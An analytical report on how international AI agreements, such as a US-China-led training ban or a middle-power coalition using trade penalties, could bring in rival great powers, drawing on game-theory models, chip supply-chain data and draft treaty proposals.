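# How International AI Agreements Could Bring In Rival Great Powers, and What Economic Pressure Does to Their Membership

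## Why major states' membership matters, and what can change their decision to join

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between governments about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, develop and use AI. Proposals range from forums for exchanging safety research to a ban on building superintelligence, which means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The rules, together with the bodies and procedures that carry them out, make up a regime. Joining is voluntary because no world government can order a state to sign, so a regime's designers have to work out why a government would want to join, which is harder the more the rules demand.

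In this report, a great power is a state strong enough to defeat an agreement's purpose by staying outside it. In AI, that means the United States and China, so their membership matters most. Of the 164 frontier models (the most advanced AI systems of their time) in one sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68 and all others 17, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of the AI supply chain.

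If either the United States or China stays out, restraint by the others mostly changes who is in front. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a US-China deal without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses, and they come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development halted. Even if both figures were doubled, a capable holdout (a state that stays outside an agreement whose members want it inside) would still limit how long everyone else's restraint could last. The second figure is also why middle powers matter. These are states with economic or technical weight that cannot compete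 at the AI frontier alone.

### Two different reasons to stay out

People often confuse two motives for refusing to join, which need different remedies. One is free-riding, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without sharing the burden. Suppose a state loses 3 by restraining itself, and its restraint brings a benefit of 2 to every state, itself included. In each cell below, the first number is State 1's result and the second is State 2's.

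| Free-riding | State 2 restrains | State 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| State 1 does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

State 1 does better by not restraining, whatever State 2 does. The same is true for State 2, so neither restrains and each gets 0, when both could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, used it to describe problems such as ozone depletion, climate change and the overfishing of tuna. A free-rider isn't acting out of fear, since it benefits when the others keep their word.

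In a race, each side fears losing to a rival that cheats on an agreement or stays out of it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to finish gets a large prize and the other a smaller one. Accelerating improves a country's odds of winning but exposes both countries to a shared harm from misuse, war or loss of control over the AI. For example, the prizes might be 10 and 2, the shared harm might be 4, and a country that holds back against an accelerating rival might still have a one-in-four chance of finishing first.

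| Race | State 2 holds back | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| State 1 accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is now a coordination game. Each state does best to show restraint if the other does (6 rather than 4) and to accelerate if the other does (2 rather than 0). Neither wants to exploit the other, but they can still end up with 2 each because neither is sure what the other is doing.

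If the shared cost is 1, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because a country that accelerates alone gets 7, which beats the 6 from mutual restraint. In the notation of Abraham and colleagues, accelerating alone stops beating mutual restraint when *c* reaches (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 with the numbers above. *A* and *B* are the prizes for first and second, *x* is the chance that a country holding back beats one that accelerates, and *c* is the shared cost. So whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, which the forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* denies, depends on how large governments believe the danger is relative to the prize. Both governments have to believe the danger is large enough to escape the dilemma. If one of them puts the cost at 1, it accelerates regardless, and its more worried rival then does better by accelerating too.

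A free-rider gains 1 by staying out whether or not State 2 restrains itself, so proof of State 2's restraint won't change the free-rider's decision, but a penalty larger than 1 would. In the race table, neither side needs a penalty, only convincing evidence that the other has slowed down.

The countries in that table are equals, but the United States and China are not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which one state can be ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe. The cost of losing control is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels plotted, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once that cost passes about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are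 in a coordination game, where each does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. Above about 8.9, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, then for costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The exact thresholds deserve little trust because the 15% is an assumption they draw from expert surveys. The more useful finding is that the state that is behind is harder to recruit, because pausing gives up its best chance of overtaking. Sharing the gains helps because, if a safe loser still gets 30% of the prize, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equals falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

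Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed two firms that can change speed at any moment, and thought the results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and in the middle range either pattern can persist. A delay before new capabilities become visible lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes holding back less attractive.

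Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, partly because they do not see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the belief that a race is under way takes hold.

### Joining and complying

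Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means following its rules after joining. Treaty designers can achieve high levels of one by sacrificing the other, or of both by requiring almost nothing of members.

States very often comply with the treaties they join. Barrett offers two possible explanations, that governments protect their reputations or that they sign only treaties requiring what they would have done anyway. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* discusses an environmental agreement for the Mediterranean whose negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions. Full membership and perfect compliance can therefore hide free-riding, because every member can do too little without breaking a rule. If the rules are strict, the states with the most to give up may stay away, or they may join and later withdraw by giving notice, after which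 the rules no longer bind them.

Barrett describes a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. For a problem like climate change, he leans towards the broad treaty, because the total cost of cutting emissions falls as more countries take part. That reasoning applies poorly to a race, because rivals who both obey a weak limit are still racing.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that for many problems, the trade-off between having more members and requiring more of them appears only if every member must adopt the same policy. An AI agreement could therefore require less of states that have no frontier developers. This approach is less helpful between the United States and China, because each fears unequal limits.

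Barrett argues that a penalty big enough to keep states in an agreement will also deter cheating "free-of-charge", because the worst thing a member can credibly do is behave as though it had never joined. This only works if the other members can detect the cheating, which is a much bigger assumption for a secret AI project than for a fishing fleet.

### What can change the decision

Governments have seven main instruments for changing whether a state joins.

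| Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|
| Non-member penalty | Members impose a tariff, trade ban or other cost on states outside, so that staying out costs more than joining. |
| Export control | A government limits the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, and can relax the limit for states that join. |
| Sanctions | Governments cut a particular state off from trade, finance or travel until it changes course. |
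| Side payment | Members give a state money, technology or a concession on another issue in return for joining. |
| Shared technology | Members get access to AI systems, computing power or research that outsiders do not. |
| Verification | Each party checks that the others are keeping the rules, so that joining does not mean taking a rival's word. |
| Entry-into-force threshold | The agreement binds nobody until a set number or weight of states has joined, so early joiners do not carry the cost alone. |

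A club is an agreement that makes joining worthwhile by giving members benefits or penalizing outsiders. Such penalties can turn joining into a coordination game, in which each state prefers to join once enough others have. This is a reason to combine the penalties with an entry threshold.

Penalties usually hurt the states that impose them as well as the target, so the target may not believe the threat. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most, because the temptation to stay out is largest there and only a stiff penalty, which is the least believable kind, would overcome it. Payments are for states that have little interest in the problem the treaty addresses, since threatening them is hard to defend unless somebody covers their costs.

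A threat against a great power that refuses to join can therefore work only if the members control something that power needs and can withstand its retaliation.

### Who holds the inputs to AI

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, and a handful of firms and countries control most steps in making them. Of the shares below, the one for chip design comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the one for cloud services from the research group Epoch AI, and the rest from Akimitsu.

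| Input | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States): over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity |
| Chip-design software | Three firms: 74% |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands): 100% |
| Manufacture of leading-edge logic chips | Taiwan: 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC (Taiwan): 90% |
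| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States): 100% |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (all United States): 71% of AI computing capacity |
| Rare earths | China: 69% of mining, 90% of processing |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China: 99% |

The United States is strong at the two ends of the AI supply chain, design and cloud, but depends on other countries in the middle. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a chain in which "no actor is fully autonomous." To keep a rival from making its own advanced chips, the United States needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, and probably of Taiwan and South Korea. This gives a few middle powers more influence over an AI agreement than their own AI industries would give them.

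China's leverage comes from minerals, and an export ban would be much more effective than a tax. Gallium makes up a negligible share of the cost of a chip, so, as Akimitsu points out, even a large price rise barely changes the price of the product. Losing the supply altogether, however, stops production. China has already used such a ban, cutting off gallium sales to the United States in 2024. But its dominance comes from refineries that it built, and other countries could build their own, so the threat should weaken over the years.

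The same might happen to America's advantage in chips, although current figures suggest otherwise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the Chinese company Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output of AI computing power in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

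On those numbers, the United States and its partners can put more pressure on China than it can put on them. Yet Chinese organisations, with that tenth of the computing power, released more frontier models in 2025 than American ones did. The number of releases is a poor measure of strength, but a shortage of chips has not pushed China out of the field, so an agreement would still need it as a member.

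The narrow supply chain could also help police an AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that because so few factories make the chips, inspectors could follow each one from fabrication to a controlled data centre. Control of these bottlenecks therefore helps states penalise free-riders and give nervous rivals evidence of compliance.

### Four views

There are four main views on how to bring in the great powers. The first, held by Scher and colleagues, is that the United States and China should strike a deal and then use their combined power to bring in everyone else. The second is that a coalition of willing states should start without one or both of them and penalise outsiders until they are better off joining. The third is that the United States and its allies should withhold chips from rivals and, if they negotiate at all, do so from a secure lead. The fourth is that the agreement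 should be open to every state and ask for little, in the hope that the obligations deepen later.

The disagreement is partly about which states must join at the start, but more about how states respond to economic pressure. A government cut off from chips may decide that staying out is worse than joining, or it may decide that the race is real and that it should build its own chips. The second and third views both depend on which of these happens. Supporters of the first view have to show that two rivals can check on each other well enough to stop the race, and supporters of the fourth have to show that a treaty with modest initial requirements will later be strengthened.

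## The case for an agreement led by the United States and China

If the United States and China agree on terms first, nobody has to force a great power to join. Each signs because it thinks continuing the race is worse than halting, and together they then pressure states that can do little to retaliate. Barrett's problem, that the harshest penalties are the least credible, is smaller when the world's two largest economies make the threat together and neither is its target.

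Starting with two countries also keeps the negotiation small. The United States and China account for most frontier models and most new AI computing power. Each additional government could block the deal, and most have little of the capability it must restrain. Sanctions would also be harder to evade. A country that loses American technology can often turn to China, but it would have no comparable supplier if both refused. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1960s, when they jointly backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

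However, all of this pressure is meant for third countries. It does not help bring in the United States or China, so the approach depends on both governments already wanting a halt.

### What the draft agreement requires

The idea of a treaty limit on AI training goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since written the most complete draft. Its fifteen articles cover what members must stop doing, who checks compliance, and what happens to states that refuse.

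The main limits apply to training, the computation that gives an AI model its abilities. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and hardware in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site both approve; monitored throughout |
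| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban would start at training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, a low threshold. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models, however large, but developers could not train new ones above the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies this caution on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and acknowledges that even this limit is a gamble.

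The hardware limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

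An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. This protects each country from the other but weakens enforcement between them. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites, need the Council's consent, so either country could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to compensate for this, and on monitoring methods that may or may not satisfy rivals.

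Withdrawal has a similar weakness. As is standard in arms control, a member can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Unusually, it must first remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, under the supervision of the Council's members. A small country might comply, but it is hard to picture the United States dismantling its AI industry under Chinese supervision, or China doing so under American supervision. The notice period also offers little protection if a government simply starts training. On the draft's own assumptions about chip efficiency, one data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days.

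Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the agreement's text.

### How it treats holdouts

The main incentive to join is access to computing. Members may own and produce AI chips under supervision, and chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval. In a November 2025 post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, MIRI also lists use of the coalition's computing clusters, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, when it costs most, so small states could join later for less.

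Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement, and could also stop those countries from renting chips through the cloud. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members. Without such a ban, firms outside the agreement could undercut member firms, which bear the cost of following the rules, and the member firms would lobby their governments to leave.

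Denying chips to a country that stays outside the agreement is a more believable penalty than an ordinary tariff. A government that taxes such a country's steel hurts its own buyers, and may drop the tax once it stops looking useful. But a coalition that fears superintelligence has reason to keep chips away from an unsupervised country even if this doesn't persuade that country to join.

If a holdout still pursues superintelligence, members can impose broader sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they can use force, which the draft calls "Protective Actions": sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI facilities. A member with credible evidence may act without the Council's approval, though the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate.

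Scher and colleagues defend making this threat explicit because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. But non-members have made no commitments under the agreement, and a state that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to hide them. The review is also weak in the most important cases, because the Council needs consensus and the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. The threat is most useful against a weak state with a few visible facilities. Threatening a nuclear power that has left the agreement could start the war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

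### Whether everyone has to join

MIRI argues that a coalition can stop outsiders from building superintelligence if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to them through the cloud. This is its reply to the common objection that some country will always stay out and build superintelligence anyway. With the United States, China and their close allies inside, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips that outsiders already own would wear out or become obsolete, and inspectors would stop them from using members' data centres for banned work. Members would also have to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or otherwise assist such work abroad, because even a few emigrating researchers could help a rogue programme a great deal.

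This is a good argument about most countries, but it cannot show that an agreement could do without China, because it assumes that China is a member. It also depends on the membership of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, because the coalition would not control the supply chain without them.

Existing chips are a problem even if all of those join. By the draft's estimate, 1,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days, while an export ban would take years to reduce a country's stock. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find but are unsure about those with 1,000. A single 10²⁴ FLOP run would probably not be dangerous with 2025 methods, and MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. These reassurances don't apply to a holdout with a large stock, so the post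 describes recruiting every country that already has very many advanced chips as vital.

The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. The agreement could do without most of the world's governments, provided that the United States, China, the chip-producing states and the owners of large data centres all joined.

### From a joint declaration to a ban

MIRI's advice on how to get there has changed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommended against smaller first steps because the situation was already out of hand. In Appendix C of the later draft, Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route, as one possible scenario:

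1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The two sides exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
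3. They negotiate the training ban and test ways of checking it, while other countries start to make commitments.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the pause to work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence under continuing safeguards.

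The opening steps require little of either government, and a 2024 US-China understanding on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons is a modest start. These steps would give each rival some of the evidence it needs, in a coordination game, that the other will cooperate. But neither has to slow down until the ban takes effect. The two governments could exchange reports and notices for years while both train larger models, and MIRI itself warns that delay makes the eventual ban harder to enforce.

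### Political will

Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. But they argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be intolerable. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support.

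Rivals have joined forces quickly before. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes how Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side in the Second World War, and how China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. The post argues that if leaders saw superintelligence as a comparable threat, they would have to set old rivalries aside.

The comparison shows that hostility between Washington and Beijing need not rule out a deal. It is less useful for judging whether they will see a common enemy. Hitler's armies had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill offered his support, whereas superintelligence does not yet exist, and the systems that might lead to it are also a source of profit and military strength. The post acknowledges that the threat may not look clear or external. Wartime coalitions also tend to break up once the danger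 passes, and an AI agreement might have to last for decades.

China's government may be harder to convince than that of the United States. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that the current kind of language model will scale to superintelligence. That doubt may make China less eager to race, but it also makes a halt look like a large sacrifice to avoid something unlikely. In the models of Abraham and of Roussel and their colleagues, a state that rates the danger low enough keeps going even if its rival stops.

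Even if China's leaders were convinced, they might balk at the terms. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examined a different treaty proposal and found that it would probably struggle in China because it rested on a mistaken view of how a one-party system works. The MIRI draft raises similar doubts because it requires members to protect citizens who report their own government's violations and to offer asylum to those who report another government's.

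### The American lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as one drawback of their plan, but they accept it because they think racing towards superintelligence is even riskier. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds that racing ahead of China would gain only a couple of months, while working out how to develop AI safely might take much longer.

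The details suggest that the United States would lose less in one respect and more in another. The training limit is the same for everyone, but the chips mostly stay where they are. The United States has far more chips than China, and its companies could keep using them to run existing models.

The larger concession is that the United States would have to give up most of its present restrictions on selling AI chips to China, because chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval. The rule for chipmaking equipment is stricter. Every transfer, even within one member's territory, needs the consent of both Council members. The United States could therefore keep blocking advanced machines for China, but China could also block new machines for factories in the United States or South Korea.

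China would get American chips and a say over its rivals' factories. That is a substantial incentive, and it may be what it takes to persuade the side that is behind in AI to join. An American president would have to defend giving up the country's main source of pressure on China in return for promises that are hard to enforce, and would probably do so only if the danger seemed close.

### Thresholds that erode

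The draft borrows heavily from arms control, which Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes as ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. One reason for doubt is that the draft's training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, allows a better model every year as developers find better algorithms and data. The limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974 did not have this problem, because a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was then.

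Scher and colleagues assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an estimate from data that end in 2023. A month later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a yearly factor of between 16 and 60 for 2023 to 2025. This estimate covers the computation needed to match a capability that others have already reached, which is what matters for a holdout trying to catch up. The table shows what would happen to the limits if those rates continued.

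| Yearly fall in computation needed | A 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years would match an original run of | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 years |

The top rate may well be too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds a severalfold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

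The research restrictions are meant to stop this erosion, and they would probably slow it a great deal, since the recent rates come from years when researchers could publish and experiment freely. The technical body's director could also tighten the limits immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. In practice, however, limits can't be enforced below a certain cluster size. If a given capability needs a third as much computation each year, the 16-chip limit has to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and Scher and colleagues warn that even clusters of just under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

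Most of the damage to the draft's rules would come before the agreement starts. MIRI chose the thresholds in November 2025 for an agreement that might begin one or two years later, and one year has already passed. The draft also lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence research. Models have become far stronger since then. Scher and colleagues say that a model able to automate much of AI research would call for more invasive controls, covering its use as well as training. Negotiators in late 2026 could keep the draft's structure, but they would need new thresholds and probably stricter rules on use.

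### Rule by two

Every other government that joins must accept the authority of Washington and Beijing, which can amend the agreement without anyone else's vote. No member can run even a medium-sized training project unless inspectors from both countries approve it, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. Other members may propose amendments, request inspections, raise disputes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on the outcome.

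Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and that a small Council can respond faster than a large one. The founders would also fund the agreement's regular budget, and could admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, for example, would have a strong claim because it could make its cooperation over lithography machines conditional on a seat, and South Korea could do the same with memory chips. A country without such leverage would have to accept the terms or lose its access to chips.

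Taiwan is the most awkward case, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. The draft suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the NPT. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites through an agreement that includes the United States. But the draft would give China a veto over the body that monitors Taiwan's chip factories, a power it doesn't have over the nuclear agency.

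A government might still prefer supervision by two powers to a race in which either could end up dominating it. In a forum proposal for middle powers, Eva B looks for a way to avoid both. The plan would work alongside technical rules like those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, but middle powers would take the initiative. They would use trade restrictions to draw other countries in and to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

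## The case for a coalition that penalises states outside it

An agreement that starts with the United States and China has to wait until both governments want one. That could take a long time, because President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The second view is that other states should accept limits on AI without waiting, and restrict trade with countries that refuse to do the same.

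In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Eva B and co-authors argue that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. It could side with the United States or China and hope that its patron wins, keeps control of the AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". Even if all this happened, the ally would have no recourse if the patron later changed its mind. They conclude that most middle powers would do better to band together and stop everyone, including the great powers, from developing superintelligence.

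### How the agreement would work

The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments can show that they are willing to take part without paying for it, or antagonising a great power while the coalition is too small to matter. After that, members do four things:

1. They accept limits and inspections like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Without the United States and China, the coalition would have to supply its own inspectors.
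2. They put export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits trade in certain chemicals with outsiders, is one precedent.
3. They agree on red lines for AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation.
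4. They treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. In extreme cases, a member could then claim a right of self-defence.

A country that stays outside the coalition but builds nothing dangerous loses only its AI trade with members. Countries that cross a red line face heavier penalties, which all members impose together, so a great power that wants to retaliate has to do so against the whole coalition. Outsiders know in advance which penalties each step would bring.

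The import restrictions would hurt members badly, because most of them depend on American AI companies. In June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its leading models, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to one of them to 15 partner countries. Washington later lifted the order, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes foreign governments as scrambling to respond to their dependence. The coalition would ask its members to cut off their own access in a similar way, possibly for years.

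The self-defence clause is the least convincing part of the proposal. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and governments disagree about whether and when it allows a state to strike first. Members could adopt a broad reading among themselves, but that wouldn't bind the country they attacked. In an online discussion, one of the proposal's authors gave military deterrence by middle powers a good chance of working. That seems optimistic, because the targets would be two nuclear powers. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, expects a great power that is losing the race to start an open war with its rival, possibly a nuclear one. A government willing to do that would be unlikely to ignore a strike by a weaker state.

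### Which states would reach 20%

The table uses rounded 2025 estimates from the International Monetary Fund (GDP at market exchange rates) and the United Nations (population). For comparison, the United States has about 26% of world GDP and 4% of world population, and China has about 17% of each.

| Possible coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
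| European Union (EU) | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and United Kingdom | 21% | 6% | No |
| EU, United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| The same rich economies, plus India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The rich democracies could easily pass the GDP test but would fall far short on population. The EU and India could start the agreement by themselves. Without India, the rich economies would need the next four most populous countries outside the great powers, or a longer list of smaller ones. India would therefore have considerable bargaining power over the terms.

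Neither test measures control over the things AI developers need. Taiwan dominates advanced chipmaking but has less than 1% of the world's GDP and population, so it adds almost nothing to either total. A coalition of the EU and India would include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, but no major producer of advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory. If the aim is to put pressure on the United States and China, a third threshold for control of the chip supply chain would make sense.

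So far, governments have only made a joint appeal. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched the initiative behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The supporters want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. They include the Netherlands, which matters more than its 1% of world GDP suggests. But joining this coalition would be a much bigger commitment than calling for testing, because a government would have to give up trade with the world's two largest economies.

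### Why a great power might join

In the race described earlier, a state that expects its rival to accelerate gets 2 by accelerating too and 0 by holding back. If the coalition imposes a penalty larger than 2 on any state that accelerates, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Such a penalty could therefore work even if the two great powers never learned to trust each other.

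Eva B and co-authors also expect the pressure to grow as members join. Suppose the coalition starts with the rich economies in the table plus India, which together have 34% of world GDP. If China joined, the coalition would have about half of world GDP, and the United States would face it alone. If the United States joined instead, the coalition would have about 60%, and China would be alone. Each great power could badly damage the other by joining, and neither would want to be the one left outside. Eva B and co-authors think this pressure could move both from racing to cooperating, as long as it came early enough.

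Joining first is risky for a great power, because it has to stop its most advanced work while its rival is still racing, and trust that the coalition's penalties will stop the rival in time. The coalition could let it join on the condition that its limits apply only once the rival joins too. But both powers could then sign conditionally and escape the penalties while they kept racing. To prevent this, the coalition would have to keep penalising each power until that power stopped its most advanced work.

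### Certifying countries instead of isolating them

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a milder use of trade. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking that they had adopted its safety standards and could enforce them. For example, a certified country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would instead ban training above that threshold. The certification scheme would not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

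Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips, AI models and other inputs. Each country's regulator would inspect its domestic companies, which protects trade secrets and might make the scheme easier for the United States and China to accept. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to do the inspections for them.

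Enforcement often fails because each government would rather let others punish a violator. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each member to write the trade restrictions into its law as a condition of certification. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. Members would enforce the restrictions by default, and would have to act together to avoid doing so. To support this use of trade, Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments may be more willing to accept such provisions in treaties they already intend to keep.

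The proposal depends more on the great powers than the middle-power agreement does. Trager and colleagues assume that countries with advanced AI industries have started to regulate them, though they allow that a smaller group could start the scheme. Washington now opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

Requiring certification would also be a much harsher penalty now than in 2023. Developers use AI to write so much software, and companies use it in so much of their work, that a strict ban on products involving American AI could cover a large part of American exports. Members would have to choose between a narrow rule, which would give the United States little reason to seek certification, and a broad one, which could start a trade war.

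### What has become of the idea since 2023

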